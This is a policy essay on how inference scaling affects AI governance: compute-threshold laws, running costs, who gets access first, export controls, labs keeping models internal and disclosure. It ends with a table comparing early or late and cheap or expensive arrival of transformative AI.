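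Inference scaling also weakens laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a California law uses 10^26 FLOP together with a company revenue test. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds, could perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference.

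Regulators may not notice such use if it is rare. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Claude produced about a billion tokens while developing it. That is a million times the length of a typical 1,000-token answer, but only 0.01% of the ten trillion tokens Ord takes as typical for training a GPT-4-level model.

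Ord first described this problem as "breaking" the strategy of governing AI through training thresholds, but in October he wrote that it would "complicate" the strategy and that governments need not abandon it. Models above the threshold benefit from inference scaling too, so they will probably remain the most capable, and the gains from extra inference often level off. He suggested that regulators test what a model can do with a large inference budget. European regulators could already base their rules on such tests, but California's law doesn't allow this.

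### When the computation goes into training

The effects are very different if developers use the extra inference during training, because they pay for it once instead of on every task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes how a developer might do this by letting a model think for a long time, training a new model to give the same answers quickly, and then repeating the process with the new model.

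DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Within 72 hours, it could beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without the computation to search through possible moves, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Training had produced a very good player that was cheap to run, but people who could afford the computation for search still had a much stronger one.

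Ord told 80,000 Hours that the same procedure had perhaps a 10% chance of working for language models, though he thought there was a substantial chance that something similar would work. If it did, a company could finish training with a transformative model that was cheap to run, and run millions of copies immediately.

The public might also get no warning. The training would exceed the European Union's threshold, but Ord notes that the law requires oversight only once a company puts the model on the European market. Until then, a company could make its best model much more capable without telling anyone. He therefore wants governments to require companies to disclose what their internal models can do and how they plan to improve them.

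### Does a high price buy time?

Some buyers will pay a high hourly price for AI if the result is valuable enough. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, and experts had missed it in two years of review. Claude took 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computation, with occasional direction from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

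That is about $1,700 an hour, 14 times a software engineer's $120. But several agents worked at once, and $100,000 would pay for only about 830 hours of an engineer's time, so the AI was cheaper than people if experts would have needed longer than that. Anthropic was also buying from itself, and the work brought it publicity. So HAWK is good evidence that someone will pay a high hourly price for important work, but weaker evidence that they will pay more than people would charge for the same result.

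The case still shows why a high price would not prevent every dangerous use. If the AI had cost 100 times as much to run, the attack would have cost $10 million. No company would pay that for ordinary programming, but an intelligence agency might well pay it to break a widely used code.

A laboratory could also use an expensive AI for its own research. The 100,000 copies in the earlier example would hardly affect most jobs, but they would far outnumber the researchers at any AI company. Laboratories already use AI heavily in this way:

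- OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay, according to Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.
- Research led by AI took about 12% of the computation Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports. Safety work took about 6%.
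- Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said that the company protects a minimum amount of computation for developing models, even when this makes customers harder to serve, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

If this research makes AI cheaper, it will shorten the period in which a high price protects jobs. Even if prices fall only at recent rates, an AI that starts at 100 times the cost of a person would cost the same as a person in about two or three years. That is enough time for a government to extend unemployment insurance, but perhaps not to rebuild an education system. Ord also warns that prices will eventually stop falling, possibly while AI is still too expensive for most tasks. Ordinary workers might then keep their jobs much longer, while laboratories and governments kept using the AI for their most valuable work.

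### Who gets access first?

When a good answer takes little computation, a $20-a-month subscription can give everyone much the same AI. Ord thinks this equal access is ending, because companies now charge more for versions that use more computation per answer. He worries less about rich customers than about the AI companies. A company could, by its own choice or at its government's request, use a million times the usual inference on a problem that mattered to it, and nobody outside would have anything comparable.

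A high running cost could also spread power among AI companies. If training is the main expense, one company can train the best model and then serve the whole market cheaply. The largest company has less of an advantage when every task is expensive, so smaller ones may survive. Ord and Wiblin expect chipmakers to get more of the profit in that case. But a developer that controls a large share of the chips could keep its advantage. Epoch AI finds that the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computation, though OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding faster than the industry in 2025.

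Control of chips would matter more if computing power were scarce. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China. If each country used its chips to run the same model, the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China.

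Copying a model's weights would not remove that advantage. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap at about four months on a different measure. With a lag that short, many other groups would soon have a similar system if transformative AI were cheap to run. If it were expensive, they could download the weights but run few copies. Both measures leave out the laboratories' unreleased models, so the true gap may be longer.

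Export controls would also affect AI use more if AI were expensive to run. But Ord expects them to become less effective, because companies can run a model in many scattered data centres, while training usually needs many chips in one place. A new American rule is meant to close part of this gap by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The rule could limit how many workers a Chinese company replaces with AI, but it would be much less useful against a group that needs only enough computing power for one attack.

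An AI could be cheap to run and still be unavailable to the public, because its developer may choose not to release it. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the two companies are debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. Some insiders suggest selling products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics, without giving customers the full model. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

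### Early or late, cheap or expensive

The table compares four cases. "Early" means within about three years and "late" means around 2035. "Cheap" means well below the cost of employing people, and "expensive" means about 100 times that cost. We assume that companies sell access to the AI once they can do so profitably.

| Case | Who gets access first | Warning for the public | Policies most likely to work |
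|---|---|---|---|
| Early and cheap | The developer, then paying customers and users of open models within months | Very little | Rules already in force, safety tests before release, protection of model weights |
| Early and expensive | The developer, its government and the richest buyers | Two or three years for most jobs, but little for research or attacks | Disclosure of internal models, limits on large-scale use of chips |
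| Late and cheap | Many companies and countries at about the same time | Years of debate, then a sudden change | Safety nets and regulators set up in advance, international agreements |
| Late and expensive | Rich buyers in many countries | The most | Laws passed after demonstrations, public funding for wider access |

An early, cheap system would leave governments the least time to respond, because the chips to run it on a huge scale would already exist. Its weights would be especially worth stealing, since a thief could run many copies cheaply. Keeping the model internal would delay job losses but could also hide how close they were.

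An early, expensive system creates the greatest inequality of access. A government could use the time before the price falls to prepare for unemployment, but only if it knows the system exists. The developer might have little reason to demonstrate the system if its most profitable use were research that kept the company ahead.

If a cheap system arrives late, governments will have had years to prepare, but its effects could be even more sudden. Even if the world's capacity to run AI only doubled every year from 2027, it would be 256 times as large by 2035. If it could have run ten million copies of the system in 2027, it could run about 2.6 billion in 2035. Chip controls might also have backfired by then, as Ord fears.

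A late system is less likely to be expensive, because hardware has been getting about 30% cheaper each year. At that rate, computation that cost $10,000 in 2027 would cost about $580 in 2035. The system could still be expensive if it needed far more computation than today's methods. In that case, society would have the longest time to adapt, but people who could not afford the AI might wait years for benefits such as better medical advice.

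Disclosure would help in all four cases, since outsiders can't learn anything from the price of a model that is not on sale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computation. The company also plans to let outside evaluators work inside it. The terms of their access will matter. When METR assessed Anthropic in October, it could say whether its findings depended on redacted information, but could not publish that information. A government that had to decide quickly whether to restrict a secret model would probably need to see the evidence itself.
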